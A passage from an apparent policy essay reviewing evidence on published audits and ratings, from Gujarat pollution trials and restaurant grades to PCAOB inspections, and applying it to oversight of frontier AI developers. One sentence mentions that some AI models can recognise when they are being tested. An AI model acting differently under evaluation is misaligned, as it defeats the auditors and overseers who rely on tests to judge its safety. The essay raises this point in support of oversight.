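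About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

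Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. When a plant exceeded the pollution limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When a plant emitted more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore far riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit, which had little reason to spend money cleaning up.

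The audit reports went to this regulator and not to the public. In the year before the trial, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten plants. The experiment is good evidence that accurate findings change behaviour when they reach someone with that much power, but it did not test how customers, investors or newspaper readers would have responded to the same reports.

The experiment is also limited evidence about who should pay auditors, because the plants in the new system got all four changes together. Changing only who paid might have achieved little, since plants could still have chosen lenient auditors, and auditors whom nobody checked could have kept the higher fee without doing the work. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This non-experimental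 evidence suggests that auditors respond to pay for accuracy even when a neutral party already pays them.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted much of the new system statewide, with software that assigns auditors at random. The International Growth Centre, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* that the state also ended negotiation over fees and introduced random checks. Its list of changes does not include the accuracy bonus.

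Some of the same researchers have since begun to test publicity in neighbouring Maharashtra, where the pollution board rates large plants from one star to five. IGC's *Clearing the air* describes a design that randomises whether a plant's rating is shown only to the plant or also to the public, which the Wisconsin researchers could not do. J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* lists the main results as forthcoming, but J-PAL reports that in a pilot, plants with public ratings were more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from a regulator. If that holds up, publicity may work partly by making officials feel obliged to act on what everyone can see.

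### School report cards in Pakistan and city ratings in China

Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017), in *Report Cards*, tested what happens when customers are given a way to compare every supplier in a market. They studied 112 villages in Pakistan's Punjab province, each with about seven schools, some public and some private. Children rarely went to school outside their village, so each village was a separate market. The researchers tested third graders. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, they gave parents and schools report cards with the child's own scores and the average score of every school in the village. They told everyone that they would repeat the exercise a year later.

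A year later, average test scores in these villages were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the other villages, private schools' fees were 17% lower, and primary enrolment was about three percentage points higher. Children at initially low-scoring private schools gained the most, 0.31 standard deviations. Children at high-scoring private schools gained nothing, but those schools cut their fees the most.

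The best schools had to charge less after the report cards showed how good they were. Andrabi and colleagues explain this with a model in which parents know only some things about a school's quality and partly judge it by its price. A bad school could charge a high price to pass itself off as good, but it would lose the profit on every pupil whose parents noticed the deception. That loss deters it only if the profit per pupil at a good school is large. When parents are poorly informed, few would notice, so the profit has to be larger. Report cards make deception easier to spot, so a smaller profit is enough to deter it, and competition can push good schools' prices down. By the same logic, an AI developer with a good reputation for safety could lose from a reliable public comparison, even if it ranked first.

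As in Wisconsin, few customers left, and the report cards had no detectable effect on how many children switched schools, although low-scoring private schools became more likely to close. Parents did have more contact with teachers at public schools and at low-scoring private ones, which may be why public schools also improved, by 0.09 standard deviations, even though they charged no fees and rarely closed. Low-scoring private schools gained more in villages with more competition (0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.15), but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from publicity, because the schools received the report cards too.

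In *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues studied Chinese city governments, which have no customers to lose. China's central government requires cities to disclose how they manage pollution, and a Chinese nonprofit, the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, publishes ratings of how well they comply. The researchers randomised which cities received a rating. Rated cities complied better than unrated ones within a year, and the effect lasted into a second year of ratings.

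The ratings did not increase public or media attention to pollution. Anderson and colleagues think the ratings worked by making it easier for the central government to see which cities were disobeying it. If so, a published rating can work even if only the organisation's superior reads it. However, the cities improved at disclosure, which the ratings measured, and this does not necessarily mean that they polluted less.

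### A laboratory test of silence

The organisations in these experiments could not keep their ratings secret, but AI developers often can. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simple two-player laboratory game to test whether people treat silence as bad news, as the theory of unravelling assumes.

One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the number, while senders earn more the higher the guess. Senders cannot lie, and disclosure costs them nothing. If everyone reasons as the theory assumes, senders reveal every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

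In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but often hid lower ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so senders could benefit from hiding low numbers. If receivers guess 2.5 when the sender is silent, for example, a sender with a 2 does better by saying nothing. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, so their silence was mostly a sensible response to receivers' credulity. Receivers became more sceptical after repeated feedback about the hidden numbers. Receivers also had an advantage over people judging a silent AI developer, because they knew that the sender had seen the number.

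### What carries over to frontier developers

The experiments test different parts of the argument for public audits. The Wisconsin study is mainly about publication, the Gujarat trial about auditors' incentives, and the laboratory game about readers' inferences. The Pakistani and Chinese trials show that ratings can change behaviour, but neither included a group that received its rating only in private. None of the experiments tests the whole sequence in which a company is audited, the public reads the result and the company fixes the fault.

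The most encouraging result for AI is that hospitals and schools improved although few of their customers left. Many customers of frontier developers would also find it hard to leave, because there are only a handful of suppliers and all may have similar faults. But the organisations in these studies answered to someone close at hand, such as parents who could complain or a regulator that could cut off the electricity. It is less clear who would hold a developer with customers all over the world to account, especially if the finding concerned a risk to strangers. The results for Gujarat's slightly dirty plants suggest that accurate reports have little effect when their readers do little to penalise poor performance.

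The form of the report matters too. Hibbard and colleagues think their result depended on wide distribution, the prospect of another report and a layout that made the best and worst hospitals obvious. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are much harder for an outsider to use, because they assess one company's argument in technical prose and do not rank the company against its rivals. A simple ranking of developers would probably attract more attention, but it could also mislead people, because no measure of catastrophic risk is as well established as a count of deaths or a pollution reading.

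Measurement is also the main obstacle to copying the Gujarat reforms. A repeat reading could expose a dishonest auditor there because two competent teams using the same procedure at the same plant should get similar numbers. But two honest teams could disagree about whether an AI model would undermine human control because they used different methods. A bonus for agreement might then lead auditors to copy the standard approach instead of looking for faults it misses. Repeat checks seem more promising for narrow factual claims about what a developer did.

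Random assignment is harder with few auditors and few companies. An auditor needs time to learn how a frontier developer works, and frequent changes would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings such as financial auditing, an assignment might need to last longer than a year. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, even when the companies they audit hire them. But they add that recent American history shows this incentive is not enough without oversight.

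Average effects are also a poor guide for an industry with so few companies. The experiments measured the average response of dozens or hundreds of organisations, some of which did not respond at all. In Wisconsin, a single large hospital erased the measured advantage of public reports. If one of the few frontier developers ignored its audit, it could cause a catastrophe by itself, even if the others improved on average.

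## Natural experiments: what published safety findings did in other industries

Governments and insurers have published safety findings about far more organisations than any randomised trial could include. Sometimes publication began on a known date or applied only above a fixed threshold, so researchers can compare organisations subject to publication with similar ones that were not. Economists call these comparisons natural experiments. Because the organisations were not assigned at random, reliable results depend on a good comparison group, and one of the best-known results in the field did not hold when researchers used a better comparison group.

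### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached a cut-off of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not disclose the cut-off, so employers could not aim to stay just below it.

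*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared workplaces with fines just above and just below a cut-off. Inspectors had visited both groups and fined them nearly the same amounts, but workplaces above the cut-off were much more likely to appear in a press release. This comparison separates the effect of publicity from the effect of being told about a fault, which the Wisconsin hospital study could do only imperfectly.

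Johnson mainly studied how other employers reacted. Later inspections found an average of 2.3 violations at businesses in the same sector and within 5 km of a workplace fined just below the cut-off, and 0.40 fewer when the fine was just above it. But the regional offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, a reduction of about 1.7 violations, or 73%. The division also magnifies the uncertainty, and Johnson's standard error is consistent with anything from about 0.4 fewer violations to the elimination of all 2.3.

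The effect was smaller within 50 km, at 0.66 fewer violations. An earlier draft by Johnson (2017) found no effect on businesses in other sectors, and no effect when false cut-offs replaced the real one. It also found about 47% fewer inspections prompted by deaths or very serious accidents, though this result was barely statistically significant. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. The draft, which counted only neighbouring workplaces within 5 km, estimated at least 40, so the figure depends heavily on which workplaces are counted.

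Employers might have been reacting to OSHA rather than to the publicity. If they mainly learned from a press release which rules OSHA was enforcing, they should have concentrated on the rules it mentioned. Violations of those rules and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22, which Johnson takes as evidence against this explanation. But violations of the other rules were more common to begin with, so the proportional fall was larger for the rules in the press release, which weakens that evidence.

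A comparison of places with strong and weak unions is more persuasive. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at businesses within 10 km, but it had no effect where unions were less common. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. This is probably because employers feared what organised workers would do with the information, but heavily unionised places differ from others in many ways, so the evidence is not conclusive. The press releases also had more effect where the main newspaper was small and local, and therefore more likely to print them.

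OSHA could stop issuing enforcement press releases at any time. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, it did so early in the first Trump administration. It has since resumed, and its *News Releases* page for February 2026 lists several employers it had cited.

### Water reports to customers

American water utilities face little competition, since nearly all are local monopolies. In 1996 Congress required them to produce a yearly report for customers on contaminants in the water and any violations of health standards, starting with 1998. Utilities with up to 500 customers only had to supply the report on request. Larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

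*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that requiring systems to mail reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) examined 46,900 systems nationwide. It matched each utility above a size threshold with a similar one below it and compared how violations changed in the two groups after 1998.

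Violations of health standards fell by about a third at utilities that had to publish their reports, and the improvement lasted for at least four years. Mailing the reports or posting them online had no clear additional effect. This is a little surprising, because Hibbard and colleagues thought wide distribution was one reason Wisconsin's hospitals responded.

It isn't clear who put pressure on the utilities. Customers could switch to bottled water, but Baker and colleagues calculate that this would reduce a household's water use by only about 3%. If voters were responsible, the effect would probably be stronger in places with richer or better-educated residents, or with different politics, but the researchers found no such differences. They think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned to run their systems better. However, utilities had been reporting violations to the federal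 government for years, so managers already knew about the faults in the new reports. Perhaps managers paid more attention to violations once they had to explain them to customers, but the researchers had no information from inside the utilities to test this.

Disinfectant kills microbes that make people ill at once, but it also creates by-products that may cause cancer years later. A water utility could therefore use more disinfectant to avoid the violations that customers worry about most, and break the limits on by-products instead. Baker and colleagues tested for this kind of gaming and found no sign of it. But they could not check whether utilities chose when and where to take samples to miss contamination, a practice that earlier research had detected in Massachusetts. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from changes in sampling rather than cleaner water. The same doubt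 applies to any AI developer that runs its own safety tests and reports the results.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Cities within the county could decide whether to adopt the rule, and most adopted it within a year.

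Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. They also found that customers began to respond to hygiene. Scores had previously made no difference to revenue, but after the cards were introduced, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Campaigners and officials cited this health result in debates about restaurant grading around the world, and scholars treated it as a model of successful disclosure.

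*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined Jin and Leslie's evidence from Los Angeles. While planning a randomised trial in Seattle, Ho and colleagues noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and wondered why a fall had been easy to detect in Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must send to the health authorities.

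The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state around 1994. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch appear to have been the main cause. Cases then fell throughout southern California as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not affected, so the end of a regional epidemic looked like a benefit of grade cards. In Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as though those had introduced grades in 1998, they found an "effect" just as large.

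The original statistical model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-borne illness followed the same trend as other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which it used as a second comparison. The two moved in opposite directions. The table gives the changes in hospital admissions after January 1998, using the rest of southern California for comparison. The figures are logarithmic, so 0.10 means roughly 10%.

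| Hospital admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California | Rest of southern California, if both illnesses had one trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

With the true trends, Los Angeles did no better than its neighbours on either measure, so the grades had no visible effect on health. Using the single trend instead makes Los Angeles seem to have done 0.14 better on food-borne illness and 0.13 worse on other disorders, for an apparent benefit of 0.27. When Ho and colleagues corrected this flaw but still used the whole of California as the comparison, the estimated effect of mandatory grades fell from 0.31 to 0.20. The outbreak is a plausible explanation for the remaining 0.20.

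In a reply of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, called this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline began in 1994, more than three years before the grades. Any benefit should also have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, but the fall was just as large and as early elsewhere.

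Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger argument, and the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence for publication. Handan-Nader, Ho and Ashwood did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But in the original paper, Jin and Leslie used the health result to show that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors had not simply become more generous. Without that result, generous marking is harder to rule out. *Fudging the nudge*, Ho's earlier study of restaurant grading elsewhere, found that San Diego's grades were badly inflated.

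Newer evidence suggests that customers respond to hygiene scores when they see them while choosing a restaurant. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to put the city's scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. The paper reports that purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get another.

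### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. The report cards adjusted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that no formula includes. Suppose the formula gives two patients a 5% risk of death, while the surgeon can see that the true risks are 3% and 7%. The surgeon can get a better score by operating only on the healthier patient, without becoming better at surgery.

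In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) investigated whether this happened. They used national records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They had to study everyone who might have needed heart surgery, not only those who had it, because if surgeons turned away the sickest patients, deaths after surgery would fall even if more heart patients died overall.

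The report cards did some good. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But doctors and hospitals also chose which patients to treat. Dranove and colleagues found that on balance the report cards led to more spending on treatment and worse health, especially for sicker patients, and concluded that patients were worse off, at least in the short run.

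A developer could be similarly selective by keeping its riskier models out of an audit's scope. An auditor who checked only the models the company submitted would see an improving record, just as a reader of New York's report cards might have seen falling death rates.

### Cars built for the crash test

Euro NCAP, a programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, rates cars using crash tests that carmakers know in advance. It published its first ratings in February 1997 after testing seven popular small cars. The Rover 100 received one star for protecting adults. Its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within the year, though the car was based on a 1980 design and might not have lasted much longer anyway. Manufacturers' main objection was that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 earned four that July. There is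 no comparison group to show how quickly other manufacturers would have improved without the ratings.

In the United States, insurers fund a similar programme at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). By 2012 most models did well in its existing frontal test, so IIHS introduced a harder one, the small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Manufacturers redesigned their cars in response. Autoblog (2016) reported that 13 companies had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, about three-quarters of which then earned a "good" rating.

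The Institute next checked whether the passenger had gained as much as the driver. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had earned "good" on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did as well there. According to Gardner Business Media's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side*, three of the others earned the second-best rating, two were "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 was "poor". The RAV4 did well on the passenger's side in the older, wider frontal test. That may be because manufacturers also sell cars in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the side where American passengers sit.

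The ratings had improved protection for drivers, but only in the type of crash the published test covered. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), so the unrated passenger side mattered. The Institute then began to rate that side too. In October 2017, The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first rated tests had a marginal or poor structure on the passenger side. These were different models from the SUVs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that manufacturers will fix a weakness once they expect someone to test for it.

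### Confidential ratings of nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other operators. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the rating and its findings confidentially to the operator, not to the public.

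*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how INPO's ratings put pressure on plant operators. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored. Executives with bad ratings had to face peers who believed that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. The operators' mutual insurer also considered the ratings when it set premiums, so operators with bad ratings paid more.

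Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, INPO sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism carried much more weight after the regulator had shown it would close a plant.

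A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Nobody can say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, since every operator joined at about the same time and the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But the case shows that an industry can improve substantially while its most candid assessments stay secret.

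### Conditions for success

In the clearest successes, someone other than the customer could put pressure on a badly run organisation. Organised workers could do so at workplaces near those OSHA publicised, and fellow executives, an insurer and a regulator could do so in the nuclear industry. The water utilities are a partial exception, because nobody has established whose reaction worried them. Publication seems most useful when it informs people who already have some power, and Johnson's results for places with weak unions suggest that it does little to create such power.

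OSHA's press releases influenced neighbouring businesses because any of them could be inspected next. This is promising for frontier AI, which has so few developers that all of them would notice a damaging report about a rival. But OSHA can inspect a business without being invited. A developer that can decline an audit, or veto the report, has much less reason to worry when a competitor gets a bad report.

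The misfires happened where organisations controlled something that affected their scores but was hidden from readers. Researchers caught the surgeons by looking at all the patients who might have needed an operation, and IIHS caught the carmakers by crashing the other side of the car. Auditors of AI developers could likewise examine systems the company did not nominate and change their tests without notice. An additional difficulty for them is that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

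INPO's secrecy would probably work less well for AI developers than it did for nuclear operators. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so a plant manager could admit a mistake to other operators without losing customers to them. Frontier AI developers compete directly, and no regulator stations inspectors inside them the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. Although INPO's ratings were secret, the public could also count reactor shutdowns and see that plants were running more reliably. Frontier AI has no comparable public count, so outsiders would have to rely on the industry's claim that confidential ratings were working.

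## Financial audits: what a century of published opinions shows

People most often compare AI audits with financial audits. British law has required companies to appoint an auditor since 1900, and American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Financial auditors therefore have a far longer public record than hospital raters or crash testers. But nearly all the opinions they publish use the same words, so most of an audit's effect must come before publication.

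### How a financial audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts and an outside accounting firm checks them. In American listed companies, a board committee chooses the auditor and the company pays. Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor who now studies the profession, says in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) that an auditor has to keep the client happy while looking for what the client did wrong, even though the audit is meant to benefit third parties.

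The auditor first works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. It tests the company's controls over its records, samples transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and challenges managers' estimates, such as how many debts will never be repaid. If it finds a material error (one large enough to matter to an investor), it asks the managers to correct it. They usually agree, because otherwise the auditor would have to qualify its opinion or declare the accounts wrong, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, generally rejects accounts with either opinion.

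Almost every listed company publishes a clean opinion, which states that its accounts are fair in all material respects. Like a certificate, the opinion does not show readers whether the auditor found nothing or insisted on a dozen corrections. The main variation is a going-concern warning, which auditors add when they doubt that the company will survive the next year.

The auditor's power comes from the law. A listed company must have an audit, and its managers break the law if they mislead the auditor. Investors who buy newly issued shares can sue an auditor that approved false accounts, and the auditor must then show that it investigated properly. In most other American lawsuits over share prices, investors must prove that the auditor acted dishonestly or recklessly, which is much harder.

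### Enron and Wirecard

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, gave clean opinions on the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. That same month, Deloitte, another large audit firm, issued a clean review of the quality of Andersen's work (Lennox and Pittman, 2010, *Auditing the auditors*). In January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded Enron documents. Clients began to leave, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

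EY gave the German payments company Wirecard clean opinions for about a decade, and continued to do so after press reports questioned its accounts. Wirecard commissioned a special audit from KPMG and published the report in April 2020. KPMG could not verify much of the profit that Wirecard attributed to business with outside partners, and the share price fell by about a quarter in a day. In June EY refused to sign the latest accounts because €1.9 billion was missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Some of EY's large German clients left. The German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. In 2021 the German parliament raised the cap on damages for a negligent audit of a listed company from €4 million to €16 million.

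KPMG's report shows that investors can react strongly to a published finding that contains new information. But Andersen and EY faced penalties only after their clients had collapsed. Auditors of AI developers would need a reason to be careful long before a comparable failure, because their audits are supposed to prevent irreversible catastrophes.

### Criticisms under seal

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. A levy on listed companies pays for most of this, so audit firms neither choose nor pay their inspectors.

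The PCAOB publishes Part I of each inspection report at once and seals Part II. Part I lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients. Part II criticizes the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its staff. Under the legal rule that Raji and colleagues mention, these criticisms stay sealed if the firm addresses them within twelve months.

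PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes how the board decides whether an audit firm has adequately addressed criticisms of its quality control. The firm submits evidence of what it has done, and PCAOB staff consider whether it has really changed anything, whether the change addresses the criticism, and whether the change works. If the board then rules against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, and the criticism becomes public unless the SEC overrules the board. The board asks whether the firm acted in good faith and made reasonable progress, so the firm doesn't have to have solved the problem. For that reason, the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warns readers not to treat publication as a broad judgment on the firm.

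While the findings are sealed, a firm can still avoid publication by fixing the fault, which gives it a reason to do so. Suppose publication would cost the firm $10 million in lost business and fixing the fault would cost $4 million. If the PCAOB published at once, the firm would lose the $10 million anyway and could only hope to win some of it back by fixing the fault. With the seal, fixing the fault saves the firm $6 million. However, the seal also gives the firm less reason to prevent faults before an inspection, because it risks losing only $4 million instead of $10 million.

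The threat also works slowly. In an example from PCAOB staff slides from summer 2026, inspectors examine audits of 2024 accounts in mid-2025. The inspection report is dated March 2026, and the firm has until March 2027 to fix the problems. The board has historically taken another four months to three years to reach a decision. If it took three years, clients would learn in 2030 about weaknesses in the audits of 2024 accounts.

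Albert Nagy (2014) found that small audit firms lost a significant share of the market after the PCAOB released its previously sealed criticisms of them. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 releases from 2004 to 2012 and found that most of the resulting auditor dismissals and resignations came within a year. Some firms deregistered, which meant giving up all their listed clients. That may protect investors from a bad auditor even if the auditor never improves.

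These results are weaker evidence that the threat of release works than they appear. Firms that ignore the PCAOB for a year may already be in decline, and some clients seem to know about the criticisms before the release. More importantly, if the threat works, the firm fixes the problem and the criticism stays sealed. Studies of released criticisms can therefore measure the penalty, but they provide little evidence of how many firms improved to avoid it.

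### Why clients ignored the inspection reports

Lennox and Pittman tested whether audit firms with more weaknesses in the public part of their reports went on to lose clients. They studied all 545 reports that the PCAOB had issued by the end of 2007 and found no connection between the number of weaknesses and later changes in market share.

The system the PCAOB replaced did better on this measure. From the late 1970s, audit firms reviewed one another. Each firm picked its own reviewer, and reviewers were lenient. Of 1,982 reviews that Lennox and Pittman collected, 96.8% gave the best grade, 2.7% the middle one and 0.5% the worst. Firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad grade, which is the kind of shopping that models of credit ratings predict. But Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that firms with clean reviews gained clients the following year and firms with bad ones lost them.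 A bad grade was so rare that it probably meant something was seriously wrong.

Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to what each report disclosed. Peer reviewers gave the firm an overall grade and published the weaknesses in its quality controls. PCAOB inspectors were more independent, but they gave no grade and kept those weaknesses confidential. They listed individual faults, and the number they listed depended mainly on how many audits they had examined. Firms with a single listed client averaged 0.5 faults, while firms with at least 100 averaged 10.5. Simply counting faults would therefore have misled clients, because earlier research had generally found that larger firms did better audits.

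Clients may pay more attention to a fault they can interpret. In *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?*, Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013) studied small audit firms that PCAOB inspectors said had missed breaches of accounting rules in their clients' accounts. Clients were more likely to leave these firms for competitors without such a finding, especially if the clients had independent and expert audit committees.

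The PCAOB also used the peer reviews. When it began its inspections in 2004, it gave priority to firms with bad reviews. Among inspected firms that already had a peer review, 12% of those inspected in 2004 had received one of the two lower grades, compared with 3% of those inspected in 2005 and none of those inspected in the next two years. A published finding can therefore influence which firms a regulator inspects first, even if the market does not react to it.

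Plaintiffs' lawyers also read the inspection reports, and Lundstrom's research, as summarised by the University of Kansas, found that published findings increase an audit firm's exposure to lawsuits. Publication therefore puts pressure on audit firms partly through liability law. The same finding would worry a firm less in a country where investors could rarely sue.

### What inspection achieves

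Inspectors can improve audits without help from clients. In 2009 the PCAOB became concerned that auditors were missing weaknesses in companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, and told its inspectors to concentrate on this. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) compared audit firms by how many such failings the inspectors found. Firms with more failings went on to report more control weaknesses at their clients, including clients whose accounts later proved wrong, and charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work. DeFond and Lennox conclude that the firms were correcting their methods in response to the inspections.

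Some governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States, which makes it possible to compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more control weaknesses, and that their clients did less to make their profits look better. This held whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The auditor's first inspection improved these companies' audits too, and by more than the threat of inspection had.

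Unlike the Gujarat trial, in which researchers assigned auditors at random, these studies did not randomize inspections, and countries that shut out inspectors may differ from others in other ways. Still, the results agree, and the improvement at companies outside the PCAOB's remit is hard to explain as a reaction to embarrassing reports about those companies.

Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more once inspections began. The inspections reached different companies at different times, depending on their auditors and the dates of their financial years. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used these differences to show that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after inspections started. Together with Lennox and Pittman's results, this suggests that people valued having an inspector more than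 anything it published about a particular firm.

Good inspection results mattered enough to KPMG that some of its partners cheated to get them. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired helped the partners obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the partners improved the files before the inspectors arrived. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues found in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* that more clients left KPMG after the scandal became public. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for using the lists and for cheating in staff exams.

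Inspectors need a legal right of entry, and political pressure may be necessary to enforce it. China kept the PCAOB out for years. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in the shares of Chinese companies if this continued, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in.

### Longer audit opinions

If standard opinions tell readers too little, more detailed ones might help. In 2013 Britain began requiring the auditors of its main listed companies to describe the greatest risks of error in the accounts, explain how they had dealt with those risks, and state how large an error had to be before they considered it material.

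Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) compared these companies with others that the rule did not cover and found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports, in audit fees or in audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) investigated why investors did not react. The risks auditors described were real, but investors already knew about most of them from the companies' own announcements and earlier reports.

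Reid and colleagues (2019) found signs that companies' accounts became more reliable after the reform, although a simultaneous change to audit committees' reports could also explain this. Burke and colleagues (2023) found that after the United States introduced a similar rule in 2019, investors did not react, but managers rewrote those notes to the accounts that auditors had singled out, apparently because they expected readers to look there.

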